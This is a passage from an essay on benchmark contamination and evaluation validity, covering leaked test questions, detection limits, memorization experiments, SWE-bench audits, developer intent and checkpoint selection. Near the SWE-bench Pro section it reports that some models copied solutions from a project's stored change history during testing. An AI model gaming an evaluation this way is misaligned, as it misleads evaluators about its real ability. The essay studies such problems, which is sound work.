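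A test at a second hospital supplies evidence for their extrapolation step, but not for their conceptualization step. The pathologists' labels define the correct answer at both hospitals, so if the labels systematically missed some kind of metastasis, a network could reproduce the mistake at both and still score well.

For the abilities people attribute to language models, such as legal reasoning, Freiesleben and Zezulka add two requirements. Researchers need a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to others, and the test has to include the kinds of performance that the theory connects with the ability. They think both are hard to satisfy, even for human abilities after decades of research. A test can leave out part of the ability, as a mathematics exam without proofs does. It can also reward something irrelevant, such as a preference for long answer options. They advise against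 simply giving language models tests designed for people, since nobody knows whether the models' internal processes are comparable to human thought.

Language models also make it harder to rely on rankings when the scores themselves are unreliable. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt points out that the models of the ImageNet era had all trained on the same data, while language models train on huge and largely unexamined collections of web text. One model's training data may contain far more material resembling the test than another's, so the worse model can rank higher. Outsiders who don't know what is in the training text also can't tell whether it already included a supposedly new source of questions.

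## How far do leaked test questions raise scores?

Test questions get into pretraining text when developers copy web pages in bulk, including code repositories, forum threads, research papers and translations. Some material was online before it became a test. For example, the tasks in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, come from bug reports in open-source projects, and both the reports and the programmers' fixes were already public.

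Test questions can also end up in the data for later stages of training. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model with public training data. At least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had filtered its data for overlap and reported ZebraLogic scores. It has since fixed the error. Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can't run this search on their models.

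### Looking for overlap

A common filter looks for matching stretches of text. OpenAI searched for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. To see how much reworded material such filters miss, Spiesberger and colleagues collected training texts that contained the substance of a test question and tried several published filters on them. For CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, the best filter removed 6.5% of these texts and all the filters together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, all the filters together removed 0.6%.

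Some benchmark makers add a canary string, a long random code, to every file so that developers can find any page that contains it and delete that page from their training data. This fails if a developer ignores the string, or if someone copies a question into a forum post without the string.

In a completion test, a researcher gives the model part of a question and asks for the rest. If the model reproduces an arbitrary detail word for word, and the researcher's hints didn't give it away, the model has almost certainly seen the text. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen it, since a model may have learned an answer without being able to recite the question.

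Training on a text raises the probability a model assigns to it, so researchers can also check the probability of the test questions. It is hard to know how probable they would have been anyway, because a plain question may be easy to predict even if the model has never seen it. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) compares detectors on collections of documents, some of which the models had trained on. With thresholds that wrongly flagged about 5% or 6% of unseen collections, a method based on average probability detected 21 of 129 seen ones. Min-K%, which uses only the least probable tokens, detected 16. The paper's own method, which needs only the text a model produces, detected 116. But whole collections should be easier to detect than a few leaked questions in a benchmark.

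Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, cite a study of 25 models, *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), in which only 201 of 335 audit results were correct. They point out that a detector may find nothing either because the benchmark is clean or because the check was too weak. Let *e* be the gap between a detector's average scores for seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. If the detector raises a false alarm 5% of the time, a check of *m* questions has an 80% chance of detecting a leak only when the leaked share is at least about

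2.49/(*e*√*m*).

With *e* = 0.5 and 500 questions, this is 22%, or 111 questions. Detecting a leak of 5% would take nearly 10,000 questions. These figures are rough, because Shihab and colleagues found in trials that the formula was unreliable when it called for only a few questions. They also found that exact copies were easier to detect than paraphrases.

### New questions modelled on old ones

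Even a confirmed leak doesn't tell us how much it raised the score. Suppose a model has a probability *a* of working out the answer to a certain type of question, and a probability *r* of remembering the answer if the question leaked. Its expected score on leaked questions is

*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*,

so the leak adds *r*(1 − *a*). If the model remembers half of the leaked answers, it gains 20 points when it could have solved 60% of the questions anyway, but only 2.5 points when it could have solved 95%.

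One way to measure the gain is to write new questions as similar as possible to the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8k, a 2021 benchmark of school arithmetic problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the new problems were harder, which could by itself explain the lower scores. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five were right 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. People solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes. Two older models that had not trained on GSM8k did about equally well on both sets. A fall in scores is therefore better evidence of overfitting here than it was for the new ImageNet photographs.

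Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on the old ones, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every model size. But even these models could do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower but still solved more than half of the new problems. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did about as well on the new problems as on the old.

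The leading models may still have seen GSM8k. By June 2024 the best scores on it were above 95%, so a model that good could have gained at most a few points from memory. Zhang and colleagues also lean towards thinking that the strongest models had learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the test.

The gap also reflects more than leakage. Its rank correlation with the probability that models assigned to the GSM8k text was only 0.36. The Llemma models' public training data included a few GSM8k problems, yet these models showed hardly any gap. One of the most overfitted models assigned the text a relatively low probability, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward used to train it carried information about the solutions. They add that developers may have collected similar problems for training, or chosen checkpoints by their GSM8k scores.

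### Inserting the test on purpose

Researchers who train their own models can insert a known number of copies and measure the effect directly. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, scattered multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks through the training text of small language models. They kept another 10,000 questions out for comparison. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio recommended in a well-known 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla. The models answered these percentages of the questions correctly:

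| Weights | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies of each test question raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the two largest models' scores by almost 16. By the formula above, the smallest model had memorized about 10% of the answers and the two largest nearly a third.

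Longer training on other text weakens the effect. When the smallest model trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, 12 copies added 18 points. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, they added nothing detectable. In another run, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies early and then continued training on fresh text. After another five times the Chinchilla amount, even the questions with 144 copies had no advantage left. When the model instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, part of the advantage remained. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment and also finds substantial forgetting, although the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant at the end of training.

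Bordt and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger model. They took OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion weights, partway through its training and inserted four copies of four benchmarks into its training data. Its scores rose by an average of 17 points. After another 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points.

Weight decay, a standard setting that slightly shrinks every weight at each step, explains part of this forgetting. Each later step multiplies what remains of an earlier update by 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% of an update remains after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, the model forgot even faster. Bordt and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, has probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data. This estimate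 extrapolates from much smaller models and doesn't cover questions that leaked late in training.

A leak during fine-tuning, which comes late in training, can raise scores a great deal. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an average score of 53.3% for a 7-billion-weight model fine-tuned on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six whole benchmarks. The same model averaged 42.5% when fine-tuned on 15,000 ordinary examples. Fine-tuning it on 1.2 million ordinary examples raised the average to 61.2%, but that took almost 90 times as many examples as the fine-tuning that included the benchmarks.

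Leaked questions seem to raise scores less when a model has to write out a full solution than when it answers multiple-choice questions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models with 34 million to 344 million weights on text that included up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Scores changed little with up to ten copies and jumped at about 100. In the experiments by Bordt and colleagues, a model about as large as the biggest of these gained 11 points on multiple-choice questions from only four copies.

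The length of the solutions is one likely reason. Suppose a model chooses each token at random according to its probabilities, and gives the right next token a 99% probability each time. It will reproduce a ten-token answer 90% of the time but a 300-token solution only 5% of the time. A model that always takes the most probable token avoids this problem. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched from that method to random choice, scores fell by a factor of about 2 for lightly contaminated models and up to 40 for heavily contaminated ones.

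Schaeffer and colleagues also changed either the wording or the numbers in the problems. Every model's score then fell to nearly zero, the same as without any leak. The high scores therefore supported only the item claim. But models this small could hardly do competition mathematics, so the result is weak evidence about a model that partly remembers a solution and can work out the rest.

### Near-duplicates

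Spiesberger and colleagues found gains on questions the model had not seen. They count a training text as a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. They looked for duplicates in 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all its later training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They converted each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, took the texts closest to each test question, and had another language model judge which were duplicates.

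Researchers found a semantic duplicate for 76% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP exercise. The MBPP figure is less alarming than it looks, because a model that learns a common technique from a duplicate has still learned some programming. One exercise, for example, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and it would be strange if a large collection of Python code didn't contain one.

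Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles in story form, in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or rewritten. Fine-tuning on texts that were similar but not duplicates changed accuracy very little. Accuracy on TrueDetective, a different set of detective puzzles, stayed at about 28%. This is only weak evidence that the gains don't transfer, because the model was close to guessing on TrueDetective before fine-tuning.

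The results for MBPP look more like ordinary learning. Training on rewritten versions of half the exercises raised accuracy on the other half by 7 points, and accuracy on HumanEval, a separate Python test, rose from 55% to 67%.

Spiesberger and colleagues then tried a more realistic mixture of 10,000 fine-tuning examples, which included four rewritten versions of each question from one half of their MuSR set. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than they did after clean fine-tuning. For Olmo 3, about half of this difference came from the clean version getting worse late in training. The mixture was still somewhat unrealistic, because duplicating 125 questions at once made MuSR 5% of the examples.

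The MuSR result suggests that use-novelty is not enough to support an ability claim. The fine-tuning data contained no version of the unseen questions, so the score on them was use-novel. The source claim was also true, because the model had become better at new MuSR questions. Only the ability claim lacked support, since there was no sign that the model had become better at reasoning elsewhere. Filtering out every copy of the unseen questions would not have helped, because the gain came from copies of other questions.

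Some models have had more of this practice than others. To make comparisons between them fairer, Hardt suggests in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems fine-tuning every model on the same examples of the task before testing. But the resulting scores would measure the fine-tuned models, not the ones people use.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

A coding benchmark can have both leaked tasks and faulty marking. In each SWE-bench task, a model gets a bug report and the code of an open-source Python project, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best score on this set was 80.9%.

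OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in at least 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the hidden tests required particular details of the solution. One test required a function called get_annotation, a name the task never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for things missing from the task description. For example, one task's tests covered three bugs, but its description mentioned only one of them.

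Bad tests are not a form of double-counting, because they would lower the score even of a model that had never seen the tasks. OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model had failed, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark.

The audit's other finding does concern double-counting. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's description and fix, including line numbers, from only the task's identifier. OpenAI published examples but no count of the tasks each model could recall, so the audit doesn't establish how many points the leak added to scores.

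The two faults make each other worse. A test that requires an unmentioned name is nearly impossible to pass by skill, but easy for a model that has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks (6.2% of the benchmark) that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that the Django web framework had added this parameter in about version 4.1. Such knowledge helps with work on Django but not with a company's private code.

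OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful progress in software development. Even without a leak, the benchmark could measure little further progress. If none of the 82 faulty tasks could be solved by skill, the highest score a model could reach without leaked answers would be 83.6%.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its questioning had found fewer and milder signs of a leak, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents, with humans making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249 in a separate review. Most of the faults were again overly strict tests and incomplete descriptions, though some tests were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

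The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top model passed 587 tasks, so even if it solved every sound one, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the same review, only about 30 tasks had lax tests. The model may have passed the others through lucky guesses or cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from a project's stored history of changes. These models found the answers during the test, so searching their training data would not have revealed the copying.

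### How much evidence survives a leak

Suppose a capable model works out 90% of the questions of some type and a weak one works out 30%. The capable model is then three times as likely to answer an unseen question correctly. If the question leaked and both models retain 90% of leaked answers, their probabilities of answering correctly rise to 0.99 and 0.93, so a right answer is almost no evidence of capability. If they retain only 5%, the probabilities are 0.905 and 0.335, and the ratio is still 2.7.

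A wrong answer is just as informative after a leak as before. The weak model is seven times as likely to give one whatever the value of *r*, because a model that gets a leaked question wrong has failed both to remember the answer and to work it out. A low score on a leaked test is therefore still good evidence that a model is weak.

Leaked questions that a model has since forgotten are a problem for a rule that discounts any score on questions from the training data. On Worrall's reading, a score on such questions keeps nearly all its value as evidence, because the developer used the questions but did not need them to achieve the score.

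A leak of a few questions can't raise a score much if it affects only those questions. If a model answers 450 of 500 questions correctly and 25 of the 500 leaked, then in the worst case it answered all 25 from memory. It still answered 425 of the other 475 correctly, or 89.5%. If 250 leaked, the worst case is 80%, and if 450 leaked, it is zero. This calculation requires an upper limit on how many questions leaked, which a weak detector can't provide. It also assumes that a leak doesn't affect the other questions, which can be false, since training on duplicates of some questions in the MuSR experiment raised the score on the rest.

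## Does it matter whether the developer meant to train on the test?

The team behind Olmo 3 filtered its training data for overlap with benchmarks, but about half of the ZebraLogic questions stayed in by mistake. It seems that nobody meant to build the model to fit ZebraLogic. Philosophers' definitions of novelty don't handle such a case well, because they were written for theorists, who usually know which facts they are building on.

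Gardner proposed an alternative to use-novelty in 1982. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he worried that a theorist may tailor a theory to a known fact without noticing, so he counted evidence as novel only if the theorist did not know it when she formulated the theory. Applied to a network, this criterion can misclassify test questions in both directions. It counts questions that leaked into the training data as novel if the developer doesn't know about the leak, and it counts questions she carefully kept out of the training data as not novel if she has read them.

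*Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* avoids the difficulty by defining accommodation in terms of what training selected the model to do, regardless of the developer's purpose. This is a sensible way to define use for a network. But most people would think much worse of a developer who trained on the answers deliberately, and the definition leaves open whether they should also think less of the model's score.

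### Two identical networks

Suppose two developers start with identical untrained networks and the same training files, which include all 500 questions and answers from the mathematics test. One developer included the questions and answers to raise the score, while the other copied a web page without noticing that they were on it. If both run the same program, with the files in the same order and the same random choices, the two networks will end up with identical weights. Both will score 90% on the test, and they will do equally well on any new questions, so the score supports the same conclusions about both.

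Asking what the developer intended raises an old objection to use-novelty. Leplin wrote in 1997 that a theorist's "hopes, expectations, knowledge, intentions, or whatever" don't seem to affect a theory's standing in a way that could make them pivotal. Barnes collects several versions of the objection in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, and uses the name "biographicalism" for the view under attack, that facts about scientists' lives matter when we assess their theories. Gardner makes the practical objection that historians often learn what a theorist knew and intended from unpublished papers, many years after other scientists had to choose between the rival theories. Thomason adds that scientific publications mostly ignore such facts, except in disputes over who was first.

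The objection is right about intentions, but what was in the training data still matters. The two developers differ only in their motives, since both networks trained on the answers. Barnes describes an example of Howson's in which the data play different roles. In one version, someone plots a set of points and then draws a bizarrely irregular curve through them. In the other, someone draws the same curve first, and the points later fall on it. Many people feel that the second curve has better support. A weak predictivist can explain this by saying that the successful prediction is a sign of some good reason for the curve's odd shape, which we can't see by looking at it. Similarly, nobody can read a network's weights, but we can learn something about them by finding out whether the network trained on the test. Once we know exactly what it trained on, knowing the developer's motive doesn't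 add anything to what we know about the weights.

### Would the model have learned the answers anyway?

Worrall's distinction between data a theorist used and data she needed also does not depend on her intentions. Leplin similarly counts an observation as novel for a theory only if someone could adequately reconstruct the reasoning that led to the theory without citing that observation, whether or not the theorist relied on it.

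For a network, the developer can check this by training a second model without the leaked questions. Suppose the original scored 90%. If the second model scores 89%, the original almost certainly didn't need the leaked answers, because its training data contained everything the second model learned from. If the second model scores 55%, the leak accounts for about 35 points. A gap of a few points is harder to interpret, since two training runs with different random choices would probably differ a little anyway. The developer would have to repeat the experiment several times to be sure.

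This is impractical for large models because training them is so expensive. By a common estimate, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. The largest model in the experiments by Bordt and colleagues, with 1.6 billion weights and 20 tokens per weight, needed about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. A hypothetical model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would need 3.6 × 10²⁵, more than 100,000 times as many. Few developers would pay for a second run of that size to check one score. Small models are a poor substitute because larger models in Bordt and colleagues' experiments gained more from the same number of copies of the test questions.

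The experiment takes much less compute if the leak occurred during fine-tuning, because the developer can go back to a checkpoint saved before the leak and repeat only the later training. But if copies of the test were scattered throughout the pretraining text, no earlier checkpoint will be both free of the test and almost fully trained.

The developer also has to decide what to remove. Suppose the training data contain a test question in both English and French. If she deletes only the English version, the model may still know the answer from the French one, and she will wrongly conclude that it didn't need the leak. If she deletes everything that could help, including textbook explanations of the method, the model will fail, but this shows only that it needed to be taught. Healey raised a related objection to Leplin's condition. He argued that the weakest premises from which a theory follows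 may always mention the observation as one of several alternatives, in which case no observation would ever count as novel. The retraining experiment can at least give a useful answer if the developer reports what she removed.

### What a motive tells outsiders

In the example of the identical networks, we know everything about the training files. Outsiders rarely do, so the developer's motive can be evidence about what the files contain. A developer who wants to raise a score has reason to include every question with its answer, add reworded versions, and place them late in training, where they have the most effect. She also has reason not to report other tests on which the model did badly. Careless copying from the web may leak the test just as badly, but is less likely to.

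The invented figures used earlier for the mathematics test illustrate how much this could matter. A score of 90% raised the probability that the model can solve fresh problems from 30% to 87% if no questions had leaked, but only to 32% if all of them had. Suppose outsiders know that the developer found some of the test in her training data, but not how much. If she put it there deliberately, they assume that all the questions leaked and put the probability at 32%. If it was an accident, they might think there is a 20% chance that all the questions leaked and an 80% chance that only a handful did, too few to matter. The score then raises the probability to about 63%. If the developer later publishes the files and all 500 questions are in them, the probability is 32% whether or not she meant to include them.

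Training on the test deliberately can also leave better evidence than doing so by accident. A developer might openly train on 250 of a test's 500 questions, keep the other 250 out, and report the two scores separately. The second score is then evidence of how well the model would do on new questions from the same source. A developer who doesn't know which questions leaked can't separate the scores.

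### Who is vouching for the model

Barnes thinks philosophers have been asking about the wrong part of a theory's history. He imagines someone who inherits a small fortune, knows little about finance, and has to choose between two advisers. Each has a detailed explanation of the past five years' price changes, but one gave his before the five years began and the other gave hers afterwards. Many people would prefer the first. The client can't judge either explanation for himself, so he has to judge the advisers.

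Barnes judges novelty by someone's basis for endorsing a theory, not by how she constructed it. She endorses a theory when she publicly gives it a high enough probability to stake some of her credibility on it. Evidence is novel relative to her endorsement if she didn't rely on observing that evidence when she endorsed the theory. Her endorsement suggests that she has reasons for believing the theory, even if we don't know what they are. If the theory's prediction then succeeds, the success supports those reasons as well.

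Barnes's definition gives odd results when applied directly to benchmark scores. Suppose a developer has watched her model solve hundreds of new problems and announces, for that reason alone, that it can do mathematics. She then runs it on an old test, unaware that the test had leaked into the training data, and it scores 90%. By Barnes's definition the score is novel, because her endorsement didn't rest on it. But a model that had merely memorized the answers would very likely have scored 90% too, so the score is weak evidence of ability. Now suppose another developer has no opinion about her model until it scores 90% on a test that wasn't in its training data. This score isn't novel in Barnes's sense, because her endorsement rests entirely on it, yet it is excellent evidence. How a network was built matters because we can't read its weights. Barnes's account is more useful for deciding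 how far to trust the developer's own opinion.

Barnes (2009), in *A paradox resolved*, describes the usual suspicion about an accommodator as the suspicion that she "endorses too highly" a theory built to fit the evidence. He distinguishes virtuous endorsers, whose stated probabilities agree with their evidence and background beliefs, from unvirtuous ones, whose probabilities don't. Whether a developer overstates her result in this way is a separate matter from whether she meant to train on the test. With the figures above, a developer who knows that all 500 questions leaked should be about 32% confident that her model can solve fresh problems. If she announces the score as though she were 87% confident, she is an unvirtuous endorser, even if the leak was an accident. A developer who deliberately trained on the test but claims only that the model can answer those 500 questions is a virtuous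 one.

Barnes also argues that an endorsement is some evidence for a theory even before any test, because competent scientists don't endorse theories without sufficient evidence. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Paradox of Predictivism*, a critical review of his book, calls this argument "rather worse than unconvincing". One scientist may start out more confident than another, and the history of science is full of endorsements that seem, in retrospect, to have rested on too little evidence. The review finds Barnes's argument about successful predictions much more convincing. The criticism of endorsements is especially strong when the endorser is a company selling the model, since the company has a reason to sound confident whatever its evidence.

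### When outsiders don't know about the leak

Dellsén points out that someone assessing a theory may not know whether it accommodated the data. He says that under weak predictivism, the advantage of prediction comes from receiving information that the theory predicted the data, and this information may be mistaken or deliberately false. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* applies his point to networks with undisclosed training data, and gives AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as an example.

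Douglas and Magnus suggest that when we can't tell whether a scientist accommodated the evidence, we can presume so and ask how much support the evidence gives on that basis. This is a cautious rule for an old and widely copied benchmark. But following it means treating a developer who carefully removed the test from the training data like one who never checked for it, and disregarding whatever the developer tells us.

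Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that all the questions leaked and that none did. With the same invented figures, a score of 90% raises the probability that the model can solve fresh problems from 30% to 45%. The developer then says there was no leak. If developers like her say this 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, her statement raises the probability only to about 50%. If they say it only 5% of the time when it is false, the probability rises to about 79%. The score is the same in both cases, so the difference between 50% and 79% comes entirely from how reliable the developer is.

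For this calculation, it doesn't matter why some of the statements are false. A company that lies can mislead people as often as one that trusts a bad filter. The reason matters more for what outsiders should expect next. A bad filter will probably miss the same kinds of text in other benchmarks, and a better filter may solve the problem. A company that lied about one test may lie about others and hide the leak from anyone who checks.

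Magnus (2011), in *Miracles, Trust, and Ennui in Barnes' Predictivism*, quotes Barnes's view that a successful prediction is direct evidence of the endorser's credibility, not of the theory's truth. Magnus adds that we trust experts only within the bounds of their expertise. If a company's claims about arithmetic have held up on new problems, we have good reason to believe its next claim about arithmetic, but weaker reason to believe its claims about legal reasoning.

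### Evidence, trust and blame

When people say that a developer cheated on a benchmark, they may mean that the score is worthless, that nobody should believe the developer, or that she did something wrong. Her intentions matter to what the score supports only as evidence of how she trained and tested the model. They also affect how far to trust her later claims, although an honest developer with poor records may be unreliable too. Her intentions bear most directly on whether she is to blame, which also depends on what she knew and how carefully she checked.

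Gardner objected to making a theory's support depend on unpublished facts about its author, but he also held that lying about whether one predicted or accommodated evidence would be dishonesty "akin to fabricating experimental results" (quoted in Douglas and Magnus). These positions are compatible, because a developer who falsely says that her model never saw the test misinforms people about how it was trained, which they need to know to interpret the score.

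A developer can also try to cheat and fail. Suppose she secretly adds four copies of a test early in a long training run, and the model has forgotten them by the end. The score is then nearly as good a measure of the model's ability as a clean one, but she is still to blame for trying, and anyone who finds out has good reason to doubt her next announcement. The Olmo 3 leak, by contrast, appears to have been an honest mistake, but it weakened the model's ZebraLogic score as evidence of reasoning ability. Outsiders could find the leak only because the team had published its training data, and that openness is a reason to trust the team's other scores more than those of a developer whose data nobody can search.

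## Does choosing a version by its test score spoil the test?

Even if a developer publishes all her training data, as the Olmo 3 team did, outsiders can't find every use of a test by searching that data. She might run several checkpoints on a benchmark and release the one with the best score. Running the test doesn't change that checkpoint's weights, but the score she reports is usually too high because it is the highest of several.

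### The best of twenty checkpoints

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints, and each would correctly answer 70% of the questions in a large pool. On a test of 500 questions drawn at random from that pool, their scores will vary by chance around 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors above 70%, or about 73.8%. The checkpoint with that score is no better than the other 19, and on 500 new questions from the pool it would score about 70%.

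In practice the errors are correlated, because checkpoints from one training run get mostly the same questions right. If the test happens to contain unusually easy questions, all the scores rise together, which doesn't favour any checkpoint. Only the part of the error that differs between checkpoints inflates the best score. With a correlation of 0.8 between any two checkpoints' errors, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − 0.8), which reduces it from 3.8 points to 1.7. If all 20 gave identical answers, there would be no excess.

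Checkpoints usually also differ in true accuracy, which is why developers compare them. Suppose the true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the errors are again independent. The best score will then average about 76.8%, and the checkpoint with that score will have a true accuracy of about 74.6%. Choosing by score therefore gains the developer about 4.6 points of real accuracy over an average checkpoint, but the winning score overstates the checkpoint's accuracy by about 2.2 points because of luck.

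Mayo's researcher, who compared children on 20 traits and reported the one difference she found, made a similar selection. If the developer had tested only one checkpoint, with a true accuracy of 70%, it would have had a 3% chance of scoring 73.8% or more. The claim that its accuracy is above 70% would therefore pass with a severity of 0.97. But if the developer tested 20 such checkpoints with independent errors, the chance that at least one would score this high is about 48%, so the same score on the same questions gives the claim a severity of only 0.52.

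*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a related simulation known as Freedman's paradox. The data contain many variables unrelated to the outcome. The analyst keeps those that happen to correlate with it, then uses the same data to fit an equation containing only those variables. The equation appears to show significant relationships, though there are none.

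A search doesn't ruin the evidence for every claim, as Mayo's search for the car that dented her Camaro shows. If the best of 20 checkpoints scores 90% on the 500 questions, that is still excellent evidence that its accuracy is above 80%. A checkpoint with 80% accuracy would have at most a 1 in 22,000 chance of scoring so well, so the chance that any of 20 such checkpoints would do so is below 1 in 1,000. Selection mainly weakens claims about differences of a few points, but leaderboards often rank models by differences of that size.

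### Versions that depend on earlier scores

Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error for one finished model on an untouched test. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from its extension to *k* versions. Each version has some small chance of a misleading score, and the chance that any of them has one is at most the sum of these chances. If the developer fixes all *k* versions before anyone draws the *n* questions, then with probability 1 − δ every score is within

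√(ln(2*k*/δ) / (2*n*))

of that version's true accuracy. With 10,000 questions and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 points for one version and 2.3 points for a thousand. Even for a million versions it is only 3.0 points, because *k* appears inside a logarithm.

However, developers rarely fix all their versions in advance. They look at the scores before deciding what to try next, so later versions depend on the test questions. Dwork's and Blum's groups call this adaptive use, and the formula does not cover it.

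Blum and Hardt describe an attack on a competition that shows how bad the result can be. Contestants submit answers to 12,000 yes-or-no questions, and the host computes their public scores from 4,000 of them. Suppose a contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 sets of random answers. Most score within about a percentage point of 50%. She keeps the sets that scored above 50% and combines them into a final set by taking the majority answer to each question. Each set she kept matches the correct answers to the 4,000 scored questions slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages into a higher public score.

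By a rough calculation, her final set will score about 61% on the 4,000 questions but still about 50% on the other 8,000. The formula holds for the 1,000 random sets, whose scores are all likely to be within 3.6 points of 50%. It fails for the final set because she used the random sets' scores to build it. In general, the error from this attack grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), which is much faster than the formula allows. An honest developer wouldn't guess at random, but ordinary trial and error may teach her about the hidden answers in the same way, though less efficiently.

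Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, restricts what contestants learn from each submission. The host chooses a margin, say one percentage point, and scores each submission privately. If the score beats the contestant's best published score by more than the margin, the host rounds it to the nearest point and publishes it. Otherwise the host repeats the previous published score. If a contestant's first submission scores 70.3%, for example, she sees 70%. Her next two score 70.8% and 64%, but she sees 70% both times and can't tell which was better. When her fourth scores 71.4%, she sees 71%.

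With this margin the record can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions she makes, and she learns very little each time it stays the same. The host's replies can therefore form only a limited number of sequences. For each sequence, we can work out in advance which versions she would submit. Blum and Hardt count the versions she could submit across all these sequences and apply the formula for fixed versions to all of them. With a suitable margin, the error in the best published score is at most roughly proportional to the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*.

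The Ladder also defeats the attack that uses random answers. Beating the record gets harder as it rises, so only about seven of 1,000 random sets of answers would do so, even if no margin were required. That leaves the contestant with too few useful sets for her majority vote.

In return for this protection, the host gives up accurate scores for all but the best submissions. The Ladder also works less well if contestants open several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that contestants can still severely overfit the leaderboard when the test is small.

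Dwork and colleagues propose another method, Thresholdout, which compares a model's average score on the training data with its score on the held-out test. If the two are close, the program returns the training score, which the developer already knew. If they are far apart, it returns the test score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget, and it stops answering when the budget runs out. Developers can check an enormous number of versions as long as few of them overfit. But a large network may answer nearly all its training questions correctly and do much worse on new ones, so almost every check would use up some of the budget.

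### Why heavy reuse did less harm than expected

Developers of image-recognition models reused the same test images for years without these protections. Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with results on CIFAR-10, a small image benchmark, and each paper may have required many evaluations. Overfitting from this reuse was therefore an obvious possible explanation when models did worse on the new ImageNet photographs that Recht and colleagues collected. *Datasets* reports that accuracy also fell on the group's new test set for CIFAR-10, by the equivalent of about five years of progress.

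The newest models lost the least accuracy, even though their developers had had the longest time to adapt to the old images. Overfitting would have caused the newest models to lose the most, so heavy reuse had not stopped developers from choosing the better models.

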